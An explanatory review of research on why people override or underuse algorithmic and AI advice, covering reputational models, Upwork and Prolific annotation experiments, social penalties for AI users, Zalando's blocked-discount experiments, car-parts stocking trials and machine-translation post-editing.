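*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) describes a worker who forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. The worker has private evidence and sees an algorithm's forecast. Half of all workers are skilled, meaning their evidence is right more often than the algorithm. The other half are unskilled, and their evidence is right less often than the algorithm but more often than a guess. Workers know which type they are, but the manager does not. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and, later, the outcome, and uses them to estimate how likely the worker is to be skilled. The worker's only aim is to make that estimate as high as possible, because future pay depends on it.

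The firm would get the most accurate forecasts if skilled workers always used their own evidence and unskilled workers always followed the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement can't last. Suppose 50 of 100 workers are skilled, and skilled workers override the algorithm 30% of the time while unskilled workers never do. On a given forecast, 35 skilled workers and all 50 unskilled workers will follow the algorithm. The manager's estimate of the chance that a worker is skilled therefore falls from 50% to 35/85, or about 41%, if the worker follows the algorithm, and rises to 100% if the worker overrides it. Even a wrong override proves skill, because unskilled workers never override. Every unskilled worker would then want to override the algorithm.

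Once they start, an override no longer proves anything by itself, and the manager has to look at the outcome too. This is what restrains the unskilled. Take a case in which skilled workers' evidence is right 90% of the time, the algorithm 80% and unskilled workers' evidence 55%. Weitzner's equations then lead to an equilibrium, a state in which the manager's beliefs are accurate and no worker can gain by acting differently. Skilled workers always report their own evidence, and unskilled workers override the algorithm in about 46% of the cases where they disagree with it. The manager's estimates of the chance that a worker is skilled are these:

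| | Worker was right | Worker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast differed from the algorithm's | 78% | 33% |
| Forecast matched the algorithm's | 53% | 12% |

For any given result, the manager thinks better of a worker who differed from the algorithm. But when unskilled workers disagree with it, their own evidence is right only 23% of the time, so the manager's estimate of them usually ends up at 33% if they override and 53% if they follow. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimate is about 43% either way, which is why unskilled workers sometimes override and sometimes follow. Skilled workers who disagree with the algorithm are right 69% of the time, so they do much better by overriding.

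The firm's forecasts would be right 85% of the time if everyone used the algorithm efficiently. In equilibrium they are right about 79% of the time, slightly less than the algorithm alone, although half of the workers are far better than it. Unskilled workers have even less reason to hold back when workers differ little in skill, because one outcome then reveals little about who is skilled. In Weitzner's own example, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. Unskilled workers then override the algorithm in more than 98% of disagreements, and overall accuracy is 58.5%.

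In the model, unskilled workers override less as the algorithm improves. Overriding becomes riskier for them and a weaker sign of skill, because skilled workers disagree with a better algorithm less often. The smaller adjustments that McKinley and colleagues observed when forecasts improved could therefore occur even if planners cared only about their reputation.

The result needs several assumptions:

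- The manager can compare the worker's forecast with the algorithm's. In a version of the model without an algorithm, workers can do no better than report their evidence honestly.
- Workers know how skilled they are, and some of them can beat the algorithm.
- Workers care about their reputation and not directly about accuracy. A guaranteed long-term wage would remove the problem, but Weitzner expects such offers to attract mainly unskilled workers.
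- Decisions are important and fairly rare. A manager who sees hundreds of scored decisions soon learns who is skilled, and one more override then adds little.

How much the evaluator sees can also matter. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), which also models workers with careers to protect, argues that accuracy suffers more when the evaluator sees every signal and decision of the person and the AI than when the evaluator sees only the final decision.

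These models show that people can override AI needlessly without being overconfident or disliking machines. It is seldom possible to tell from field records whether real workers do the same. For example, pretrial judges change how they use algorithms under public scrutiny, but they face that scrutiny while campaigning for re-election, so the campaign itself could explain the change.

### 450 annotators on Upwork

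For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers in the United States through the online marketplace Upwork in July 2025. All had experience in data annotation (labelling data to train AI systems) or related work such as data entry. Each worker assigned 50 blurred images to one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. After answering, the worker saw an AI system's recommendation for that image and could keep the original answer or, if the AI's was different, switch to it. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was true, and that it sometimes misclassified images that people find easy.

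The job paid a flat $10. The incentive to do well was a second job at $20, which the company would offer to about 30% of the workers with the help of scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. The specialist would never meet them and would see only an anonymous profile. What the profile contained depended on the condition to which Almog had randomly assigned the worker:

- **Private:** the specialist would see only the worker's final accuracy.
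- **Public:** the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- **Public with Information:** the specialist would see the same two figures, and the workers learned that the specialist had received an assurance that all candidates had passed a careful screening and had a solid record on Upwork.

After the task, an experienced HR specialist, also hired on Upwork, scored every worker from 0 to 100. Workers in all three conditions had known that the specialist was told to favour whoever would be most accurate in another session of the same AI-assisted task. They did not see the formula for offers, which gave the lowest-scoring tenth of each condition a 22% chance and the highest-scoring tenth a 40% chance. Because offers depended largely on luck, Almog's second group did not consist only of top performers.

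The images, the AI, the pay and the stated standard were the same for everyone. The only difference was what the evaluator would know. All wrong answers counted equally, so unequal blame is unlikely to explain the result. The number of second jobs was fixed, so workers had less reason to fear that relying on the AI would leave them without any future work.

The figures below add Almog's estimated effects to the averages for the private condition:

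| | Private | Public | Public with Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.3% | 76.5% |

With the two public conditions combined, workers adopted the AI's recommendation on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Both differences were significant at the 1% level and lasted through all 50 images. Almog found no sign that they came from one gender, ethnic group or education level, or from newcomers to the platform.

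Workers whose reliance was visible followed the AI less, and they did not measurably make up for this by trying harder or by choosing more carefully which advice to refuse. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not measurably more accurate. Their extra refusals were also no better than random ones. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the recommendations that workers in the private condition had accepted, those workers' gain in accuracy from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the observed workers gained.

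Concern about the evaluator explains only part of the lost accuracy, however. Workers would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation. Those in the private condition scored 5.9 points below that, and visibility widened the gap to 8.6 points. About two-thirds of the shortfall was therefore present even when nobody would see how often workers used the AI, so it needs another explanation, such as overconfidence. No worker's first answers were more accurate than the AI's, but with its help 24.7% of workers in the private condition beat it, compared with 18.5% of those who were observed.

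The effect is also somewhat broader than the one in Weitzner's model, which assumes that some workers can outperform the algorithm and best fits rare, important decisions. In this study, no annotator could outperform the algorithm unaided, and the evaluator had a score based on 50 images. By the model's reasoning, rejecting good advice should have been a poor way to impress the evaluator.

### What the workers feared

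Almog used the public feedback that employers leave on Upwork profiles to find out what workers thought heavy reliance on AI would reveal about them. After the last image, each worker could choose one of three statements to end their feedback: that they worked hard, were skilled at such tasks, or had confidence in their own judgement. Future employers would read the feedback, which gave workers a reason to choose well. Almog also told workers in the two public conditions that the feedback would include whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average, and that the statement they chose could ease an employer's concerns about heavy use.

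In the private condition, 57.3% of workers chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence in their judgement. When the feedback would also report AI use, the share choosing confidence more than doubled, to 25.8%, while effort fell to 48.7% and skill to about 25%. In a questionnaire, workers rated confidence in one's judgement as the least important of the three traits to signal for Upwork jobs in general, but the most important for jobs involving AI.

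This is unusually direct evidence about motive, and it fits a reviewer's position closely, since judgement is what an organisation expects a reviewer to contribute. It has two weaknesses. Effort was still the most popular choice, so confidence was the fear that grew most and not necessarily the largest one. And the workers who shifted towards confidence had just read that heavy reliance might worry employers, which could have put the idea into their heads. (In the end nobody's feedback mentioned AI use, because about 30% of the workers asked to leave it out.)

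The reassurance about candidates' records did not help, as the two public conditions were statistically indistinguishable. Almog had expected it to bring workers' behaviour partway back to that of the private condition, on the theory that people with an established reputation have less to prove. In the questionnaire, workers often said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. It was also a weak test of the theory because it praised all the candidates equally, so workers competing for a limited number of contracts still had to stand out.

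The workers' fears had some basis. Almog asked 93 rehired workers from the public conditions to score 20 real profiles, each showing a colleague's accuracy and AI use in the first job. Each evaluator would be matched with one of these colleagues, more probably one they had ranked highly, and would earn $0.25 for every correct answer the colleague gave in the second job, so only accuracy should have mattered to them. On average, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy but took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use. Three extra switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one mistake did. AI use had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 evaluators, 69 of whom penalised it.

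The penalty may reflect a judgment about skill rather than prejudice against AI. If two people have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less often probably got more images right unaided, and an evaluator might reasonably prefer that person. The evaluators had also read the earlier warning that heavy AI use could worry employers. Whatever the explanation, an annotator who expects such a penalty has a reason to refuse good advice.

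In Almog's model of the task, κ is the chance that the AI is right, and λ is the number of points of accuracy that an evaluator would give up for a one-point drop in AI use. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their first answer is below κ. If the evaluator penalises switching, the cut-off that gives the worker the best score falls to κ − λ. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.36, that cut-off is 0.49, so someone who is 60% sure of their first answer should switch in private but keep it when the evaluator is watching.

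The observed workers gave up more accuracy than this calculation justifies. At the evaluators' rate, their 4.3-point drop in AI use was worth about 1.5 points of score, but their 2.7-point drop in accuracy took away 2.7. If the HR specialist weighed the two figures as the workers did, using AI less made them look about one point worse. They may have overestimated the penalty for using AI, or they may have refused advice on images where they should have known that their own answer was poor. The comparison with random refusals supports the second explanation.

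### When looking good earns nothing

In the Upwork experiment, a good impression could lead to more work. A companion study, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), removed that reward, so nobody's opinion of the participants could change what they earned. It used the same kind of task with 220 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They received $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer was right on one randomly chosen image.

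At the end, everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two in which Almog told them whether they had won the bonus. Half learned before starting that the call would also include a review of how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average. They did not have to speak during the call, and their screen names showed only an identification number.

The prospect of this brief review lowered adoption of the AI's recommendations from 44.0% of images to 39.5%, and accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog calculates that the additional answers participants kept were right about 25% of the time, while the AI was right 85% of the time. More participants felt uneasy about the call when it included the review (42 of 110, compared with 27 of 110). Fewer strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 compared with 55), which suggests that some knew they were underusing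 it.

People therefore care how they look even to a stranger with no power over them. But this cost them only about 14 cents on average, because their chance of winning $5 fell by 2.7 percentage points. The experiment can't show how many people would give up more. The sample may also understate the effect, since people who dislike video calls would have avoided the study.

The decline in AI use was 9.6 points larger among participants from ethnic minorities than among white participants, who barely responded to the review. This result is tentative, because Almog describes the analysis as exploratory and the difference did not appear in the larger Upwork experiment.

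### Declining advice and editing finished work

In both experiments, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, so they could look independent with no effort by keeping their own. A reviewer who receives a finished draft or forecast has to change something to look equally independent. People who dislike extra work may not bother, which would make the effect smaller among reviewers. But the effect could also be larger, because a reviewer who approves everything has made no visible contribution, while the annotators always had their first answers. We can't tell from these experiments which difference matters more.

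It is also uncertain how the effect would develop over time, because each task took only about half an hour. Almog expects stronger effects in ordinary workplaces, where standards are vaguer and tasks more varied, but adds that workers in longer relationships may worry less, because employers gradually learn more about them. In the companion paper, however, Almog suggests that longer relationships could strengthen the effect, because workers have more reputation at stake. Weitzner's reasoning suggests a weaker effect when decisions are frequent, because a manager with a long record of results can infer less from any one override. A longer experiment in which evaluators gradually receive accuracy records could show whether the effect fades.

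Some workers may have followed the AI less because they thought the employer wanted them to. A company that counts how often annotators copy the AI may appear to want less copying, particularly if it collects human labels to train other systems. Almog tried to prevent this reading by telling workers that accuracy was the standard, but some could have doubted it. Those workers would follow the AI more if the company credibly asked them to, while workers afraid of seeming to lack judgement might not.

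The two experiments also did not replace the AI with a human adviser. Annotators might be just as reluctant to be seen copying a colleague, in which case they would fear seeming dependent on any adviser, not just an AI.

### How colleagues judge people who use AI

In four experiments with 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work expect others to doubt their competence and motivation, and that others do. In one of the experiments, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, from a human coworker or from nobody. On first impression, they rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the employees in either of the other groups.

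The penalty depends on the judge and the task. In a third experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and earned more if their chosen candidate performed well. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not either, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose candidates who used it daily. In the fourth experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task well suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails.

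That last finding seems to conflict with the Upwork results, since sorting images was plainly suited to an AI that was right 85% of the time. But the evaluators had different information in the two cases. Reif and colleagues described candidates who used AI as a regular tool. The Upwork profiles showed how often a worker had abandoned their own answer for the AI's, and each switch was also a sign that the first answer had probably been wrong. A reviewer's record of accepted output is more like the first kind of information, because it usually contains no earlier answer for the AI to correct.

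Experts can think AI is useful and still think less of a colleague who uses it. In Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a large American hospital system, read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the physician's clinical skill on a scale from 1 to 7:

| How the physician used generative AI | Average rating of clinical skill |
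|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 |
| To check their own decision | 4.99 |
| As the main tool for making the decision | 3.79 |

The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessment. A physician who decided first and then consulted the AI lost less than half as much standing in their eyes as one who relied on it from the start. Reviewers usually see the AI's output before forming their own opinion, so they resemble the physician who was rated lowest. The clinicians were volunteers from a single organisation who judged a fictional colleague, and 123 others started the survey but did not finish it.

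People can be penalised for using AI even when their work looks just as good. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers identical code and varied only the account of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites a similar finding by researchers at the software company Atlassian. Employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even when the quality of the work was the same. The organisation's culture around AI affected the strength of the penalty.

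Patients react much as colleagues do. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which makes it less likely that the penalty will fade simply because a generation used to AI takes over.

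In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to punish AI users, since rating fictional people costs nothing. One group counted small pictures in grids for a bonus of up to £1, and most of them could look up an LLM's answers, which were always correct. Then 491 other people each received £0.40 and could spend some of it to destroy part of a counter's bonus, without gaining anything themselves. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of counters who had used the LLM for every grid. The punishment rose steadily with the number of grids on which a counter had used the LLM, so it was not just indiscriminate spite.

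Every counter these participants judged had a perfect score, so they were probably punishing what they saw as unearned money rather than poor results. A reviewer could face this kind of disapproval as well as doubt about their judgement. A colleague may think that approving the AI's output is too easy to deserve a salary, while a manager wonders whether the reviewer can do anything else.

Niszczota and Grützner also compared counters whose LLM use was recorded with counters who reported their own use. People who said they had not used the LLM lost more of their bonus than people whose records showed they hadn't, apparently because participants doubted their word. A reviewer who reports checking an output and finding nothing wrong makes a claim that is similarly hard to verify, and an edit may be more convincing evidence that they checked. The experiment did not test whether managers also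 distrust such reviewers.

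## Managers who override algorithms for pricing and stock

Retail managers who override an algorithm can cost their company money, but it is harder to tell whether they do than it is with forecasts. Forecast value added compares two forecasts with the same sales, whereas a shop that cuts the price of a boot never learns how many pairs it would have sold at the old price. Some retailers have measured the effect of overrides with an experiment. Managers propose overrides as usual, and the company randomly chooses which to carry out and which to block. The difference in profit between the two groups shows what the overrides were worth.

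Retailers allow overrides partly because unsupervised software can fail badly. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes a case in which pricing algorithms that tracked competitors listed a textbook at $23 million. In another case it describes, such algorithms priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

### How Zalando sets discounts

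Zalando is an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando prices clothes and reports two experiments on its managers' overrides. Three of the four authors worked at the company.

At Zalando, every product starts at full price. An algorithm later gives it a discount of between 0% and 70%, which can differ by country. Each week the algorithm forecasts demand at 15 possible discounts, then picks the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails, such as a limit on how far a price can move in one week, reduce the damage from a bad forecast. Forecasts are least reliable for discounts that the company has rarely tried. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a presentation on the system, gives the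 example of best-sellers, which never receive deep discounts, so there is no sales data on how such discounts would affect demand for them.

Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the algorithm's price and can propose a bigger discount, usually once a week. They follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the data. However, they always propose the same discount for a product in every country, because setting separate ones for so many products and markets would take too much work.

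Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals for each country in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only that the overall level of discounts fits the country's business constraints. A second person therefore signs off on every override, but nobody at this stage judges whether an individual override is a good idea.

At Zalando, managers' overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. The low share of profit relative to revenue may reflect poor pricing decisions, or managers may have picked products that were already selling poorly. Zalando had to block some overrides to distinguish between these explanations.

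### Two experiments with blocked overrides

For the first experiment, Zalando limited its risk by blocking only overrides that it forecast would do poorly. It ranked each override by how much higher or lower the predicted profit margin was at the manager's price than at the algorithm's. In a simplified, invented example, a coat costs Zalando €40. Zalando forecasts 100 sales at the algorithm's price of €70, for a profit of €3,000, and 130 sales at the manager's price of €60, for a profit of €2,600. The override ranks low because Zalando expects it to reduce profit by €400.

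The experiment covered the lower-ranked half of overrides, on 32,897 products in 12 countries, and lasted 15 days. Zalando blocked the overrides in a randomly chosen treatment group and let them through in a control group. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their proposals in response. Zalando assigned whole clusters of similar products to one group or the other, because a shopper put off by the price of one boot might otherwise have bought a similar discounted boot from the control group, which would have exaggerated the difference.

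The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. Managers had proposed, and pricing managers had approved, overrides for about 7% of product-country combinations.

In both experiments, the researchers compared how much each group's results changed from before the experiment to during it. The table shows the effect of blocking overrides on the products that would otherwise have had them. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

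| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lower-ranked half | +36% | −65% | −60% | +236.5% (+178% to +295%) |
| Second experiment, all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −12.7% (−29% to +4%) |
| Second experiment, lower-ranked half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (−9% to +30%) |
| Second experiment, higher-ranked half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32.1% (−54% to −11%) |

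(Huelden and colleagues give the first two price rises as 30% and 14%, because they read changes in the logarithm of price directly as percentages.)

Compared with the algorithm's prices, the managers' discounts in the first experiment nearly tripled sales and raised revenue two and a half times, but they greatly reduced Zalando's profit.

The 237% is the gain divided by the absolute size of the profit or loss that the products would otherwise have made. Turning a €100 loss into a €137 profit is therefore a 237% gain, and so is raising a €100 profit to €337. Huelden and colleagues publish no euro amounts, but they mention that half of these products would have made a profit and half a loss. The profits and losses partly cancel out, so the baseline is small and the percentage is large.

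In the second experiment, blocking all overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit. But the confidence interval runs from a 29% loss to a 4% gain, so the overrides may well have been earning Zalando money. Comparing the groups only during the experiment suggests a 30% loss from blocking, but that figure is less trustworthy because the products with blocked overrides were already earning about 22% less before the experiment, possibly by chance.

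Blocking discounts reduced sales by 5.5% across the whole range, including the products that managers had left alone. Profit fell by 3.6%, but this change was not statistically significant. Average prices fell by 0.3%, even though blocking a discount can only raise that product's price. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm offset the missing discounts by lowering other prices slightly.

### Why the two results differ

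The main explanation is that the experiments blocked different overrides. The first experiment left out all the higher-ranked overrides, and in the second, blocking those reduced profit by about a third. The average effect of good and bad overrides together can easily be near zero.

This does not explain why the lower-ranked half did so much worse in the first experiment than in the second. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant effect in the second to its smaller number of observations. But even the top of that interval, a 30% gain, is far below the 237% gain in the first experiment. The first experiment's small baseline accounts for some of the gap. The overrides were also milder in the second experiment, since removing them raised prices by 15% instead of 36%, and the two experiments covered different numbers of countries. A company that blocks poor overrides would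 usually gain less than 237%.

Both experiments were also too short to follow unsold clothes to the end of the season. Category managers told the researchers that they often propose discounts to clear overstocked products. If Zalando blocks such a discount, it may earn more this week but have to cut the price further later.

Managers' overrides can also affect an algorithm's later pricing decisions by changing the demand data it learns from, according to an analysis summarised by the consultancy Charles River Associates. Early overrides can be valuable for this reason, while later ones help most when they correct the algorithm's errors. A discount that loses money this week might give the algorithm useful data about demand. A two-week experiment would include the loss, but most of the benefit would come after it ended.

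### Predicted profit as a filter

Zalando could keep the good overrides by using the ranking that made the first experiment safer. It could rank proposals by the predicted difference in margin, allow those that rank high and block the rest. In the second experiment, the effect of blocking on profit differed by 43 percentage points between the two halves. Huelden and colleagues do not test this difference directly, but if the two estimates are independent, its standard error is about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

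The algorithm chooses the most profitable price it can find, yet its own forecasts can favour a manager's price. Huelden and colleagues believe the guardrails are the reason. Suppose a second coat also costs €40, and the limit on weekly changes keeps its price at €90. The forecast at that price is 20 sales and a profit of €1,000. The manager, who does not have to observe the limit, proposes €70, at which the forecast is 50 sales and a profit of €1,500. The manager's judgement and the forecast act as checks on each other, and both favour going beyond the guardrail. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the guardrails to test it.

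Removing the overrides raised prices by about 15% in both halves of the second experiment, so a rule based on discount size alone would probably have done badly at separating profitable overrides from unprofitable ones.

The filter relies on the same data as the algorithm, so it may block overrides based on information that only the manager has. For example, a manager may notice a new trend before it appears in the data and propose a price that conflicts with the system's forecast. Lower-ranked overrides did worse on average in the experiments, but some of them may still have been excellent. If Zalando adopted the filter, it could keep letting through a random sample of low-ranked overrides to check that blocking them was still justified.

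Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, studied a similar case at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They built a model of each salesperson's past pricing and showed its recommended price to that salesperson while they were preparing a quote. Profits rose by 11% compared with quotes prepared without it. The researchers calculate that the models would price most quotes more profitably, but that salespeople would do better on unusual or complex ones. They therefore propose another model to decide which quotes to automate. Unlike Zalando's filter, it would assign the work before the person had made a decision.

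### Car parts that merchants kept in stock

The clearest evidence that overrides can lose money on average comes from an American car parts retailer. Its merchants have the hard job of deciding what each shop stocks. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains that each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which do not fit other models. Customers can't wait for a part to arrive, yet a typical part sells only about once a year.

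The retailer introduced software that forecast demand for each part in each shop and flagged weak products for removal. The forecasts were based on local car registrations, the weather and past sales. Merchants could override the software and keep a flagged product on the shelf, and they did so more than half the time.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial at a retailer. For each product, the retailer randomly selected 15% of the shops where the software had flagged that product and followed the software's decision there. It followed the merchant's decision in the other 85%. This let the researchers compare results for the same product under the software's and the merchant's decisions.

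Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. The statistical evidence is stronger for this difference between product stages than for the average loss. In the researchers' alternative analyses, five of seven estimates of the average loss were significant only at the 10% level, while the increase for growth-stage products was always significant at the 1% level.

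The retailer put the cost of holding a product at 25% of its purchase cost, so an override that looks reasonable can lose money. A hypothetical part that costs $40, sells for $70 and has a 30% chance of selling in a given year would earn an average of $9 a year in margin but cost $10 to hold, a loss of $1 a year. The part would still sell in three years out of ten, and the merchant may then conclude that the override was right. If the true chance of a sale were 50%, keeping the part would earn $5 a year, so a merchant who has reason to expect that higher figure should override the software.

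Merchants often have a reason to override the software when a part is new. The software has no sales history to work from, and car owners go to dealerships for parts during the warranty period. The dealerships buy from the original manufacturers, which often supply the independent retailers too, so a merchant can ask a contact at a manufacturer how a new part is selling. Merchants said in interviews that they had these conversations all the time. By the time a part is mature, the software has a long record of sales, and the merchant's contacts have less to add.

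### A later experiment in which overrides paid

The 2025 experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, in which overrides raised profit by 4.92%, took place in the same trade. The results may differ because of what the merchants could change. In the earlier experiment they overruled the final decision to remove a product, while in the later one they adjusted the sales forecast and an algorithm still worked out how much to stock. The earlier experiment was also limited to products the software had already flagged as weak. The researchers did not compare the two arrangements directly, so it is uncertain which difference mattered.

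Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix breaks down the effect of the merchants' adjustments on forecast accuracy in much the same way as the formula for mean squared error in the first section. The adjustments added about 2,361 to the variance of the forecast errors because they themselves varied, but removed about 4,130 because they tended to go in the right direction, for a net reduction of about 1,768.

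The tenth of the 17,476 products with the highest total margin in the previous year accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in profit, and the next tenth for almost all the rest. In three of the lower tenths, profits were higher without the merchants, although in one the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Merchants added more value for new products than for established ones, as in the earlier experiment. They also added more for parts from large suppliers.

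Among established products, the merchants changed forecasts almost as often for low-margin products (79%), where the changes made no measurable difference to profit, as for high-margin ones (82%), where the changes raised it. Thousands of these adjustments were probably unnecessary for profit. They did no harm on average, but they took up merchants' time. The easiest improvement at this company might be for merchants to review fewer products.

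### What the experiments cannot say about motive

According to George Mason University, the car-parts retailer wanted to know whether its merchants rejected the software's advice out of "sheer pride" or because they had information the software lacked. The retailer can't tell which from profit, because a merchant acting out of pride may still be right about a new part, and one acting in good faith may be wrong about an old one.

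The experiments could not show why managers overrode the algorithms. The retailers randomly varied what happened to overrides after managers had proposed them, but not what managers knew, how they were paid or who would see their decisions. The managers' motives were therefore the same in both groups.

Huelden and colleagues suggest several reasons for the overrides at Zalando. Managers may have private information about fashion, or be overconfident. They may distrust an algorithm whose workings they can't see, a reason category managers confirmed in interviews. They may also judge a discount by its effect in one country and overlook its effect in others. The researchers did not test these explanations against each other, and they call for more work on distrust in particular.

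They do have some evidence that overrides were unprofitable partly because managers applied the same discount across countries. When Zalando blocked overrides, prices varied more from country to country. But blocking uniform discounts would restore that variation even if their uniformity wasn't what made them unprofitable. A better test would be to let managers set a separate discount for each country and check whether their overrides then earned more.

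Sales figures may have encouraged managers to keep overriding the algorithm. In the second experiment, overrides raised sales of the affected products by about 65% compared with the algorithm's prices. Even the discounts in the first experiment would have looked successful to anyone who checked only sales or revenue. A manager who sees a slow product start to sell could honestly believe the override worked, and one who wanted results to show a superior could point to the same increase.

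Huelden and colleagues do not include the wish to justify a role among the motives they propose. That motive is less likely at Zalando because the pricing managers do not look at individual discounts and category managers left most prices alone. But an average category contains about 39,000 products, so changing 7% of them would still mean about 2,700 changes, enough for a manager to appear busy. Gouttes adds that the pricing managers, not the tool, are responsible for meeting the company's financial targets. They may therefore approve discounts that bring in revenue now at some cost to profit because they need to meet those targets, not because they want to seem useful.

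Other researchers have been quick to link poor overrides to attitudes to machines. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the journal *Management Science*, cites Kesavan and Kushwaha in a passage on how aversion to algorithms can harm performance. But Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment measured what the overrides cost, and merchants might have kept the same parts if a colleague had recommended removing them. The nearly equal override rates in the later experiment fit better with a habit of blending two estimates in a constant proportion, though merchants who wanted to show their influence on every decision would produce much the same rates.

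Managers do not always intervene as soon as they are allowed to. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. The managers began changing prices only after two months, and then tended to raise them. If they had felt a strong need to show their value, they would probably have acted sooner, though they may have needed time to learn how.

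A study of another set of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer found that pressure from other people can also produce bad overrides. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues report that managers overrode the software in 48% of decisions about one category of parts. In 38% of all decisions they overrode it when they probably should not have, which implies that only about 21% of overrides were justified. These figures come from company records, not from an experiment that blocked overrides at random, so they depend on how well the researchers could judge what would have sold.

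Some of the shops belonged to the company and others to independent owners, who worried more about cash and suspected the software was a ploy to sell them stock. Managers overrode it about equally often for both kinds of shop. But only 7% of their overrides for company shops reduced the stock, compared with 37% for independent ones, and many of those cuts removed parts that would probably have sold. The managers apparently made them to satisfy the owners.

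## Translators who correct machine translation

Most sentences have several correct translations, and a translator can swap one for another without improving the text. No later outcome therefore shows whether a change was right, as sales do for a forecast, so researchers have to judge each change individually. This lets them count needless changes directly, but not determine why translators made them.

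### Sorting edits by correctness and necessity

Translators call correcting a machine translation "post-editing." *Investigating post-editing* (Stasimioti and Sosoni, 2021) distinguishes two levels. Full post-editing should make the text good enough to publish, while light post-editing corrects inaccuracies but leaves style and fluency alone. A stylistic edit can therefore be useful in full post-editing but unnecessary in light post-editing.

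Suppose a sentence in a French manual means "Never start the pump without water", but the machine translates it as "Always start the pump without water". The translator changes this to "Never activate the pump without water". Changing "Always" to "Never" is necessary because the draft reverses the meaning, but changing "start" to "activate" is only a preference.

A test that de Almeida (2013) set out in *Translating the post-editor* asks what would happen without the change. If the sentence would be ungrammatical, or would not match the content of the source, the change is essential. Otherwise it is preferential. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, also ask whether the new wording is correct, which gives four kinds of edit:

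- **Necessary and correct:** "Always" becomes "Never".
- **Necessary but incorrect:** "Always" becomes "Sometimes", so the sentence is still wrong.
- **Unnecessary but correct:** "start" becomes "activate".
- **Unnecessary and incorrect:** "start" becomes "stop", which introduces an error.

Researchers usually count the errors that translators leave in place as well.

### Results from older systems

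The main counts of unnecessary edits come from studies of translation systems built in 2018 or earlier. In de Almeida's study, eight translators working into French and ten working into Brazilian Portuguese corrected machine-translated text about information technology. Preferential changes made up 24.6% of the items recorded for French and 15.6% for Portuguese. Koponen and Salmi cite this as up to 25% of edits, but the items also include errors that translators failed to correct. Preferential changes were about 28% and 18% of the changes translators made. There was no clear link between the translators' experience and their performance.

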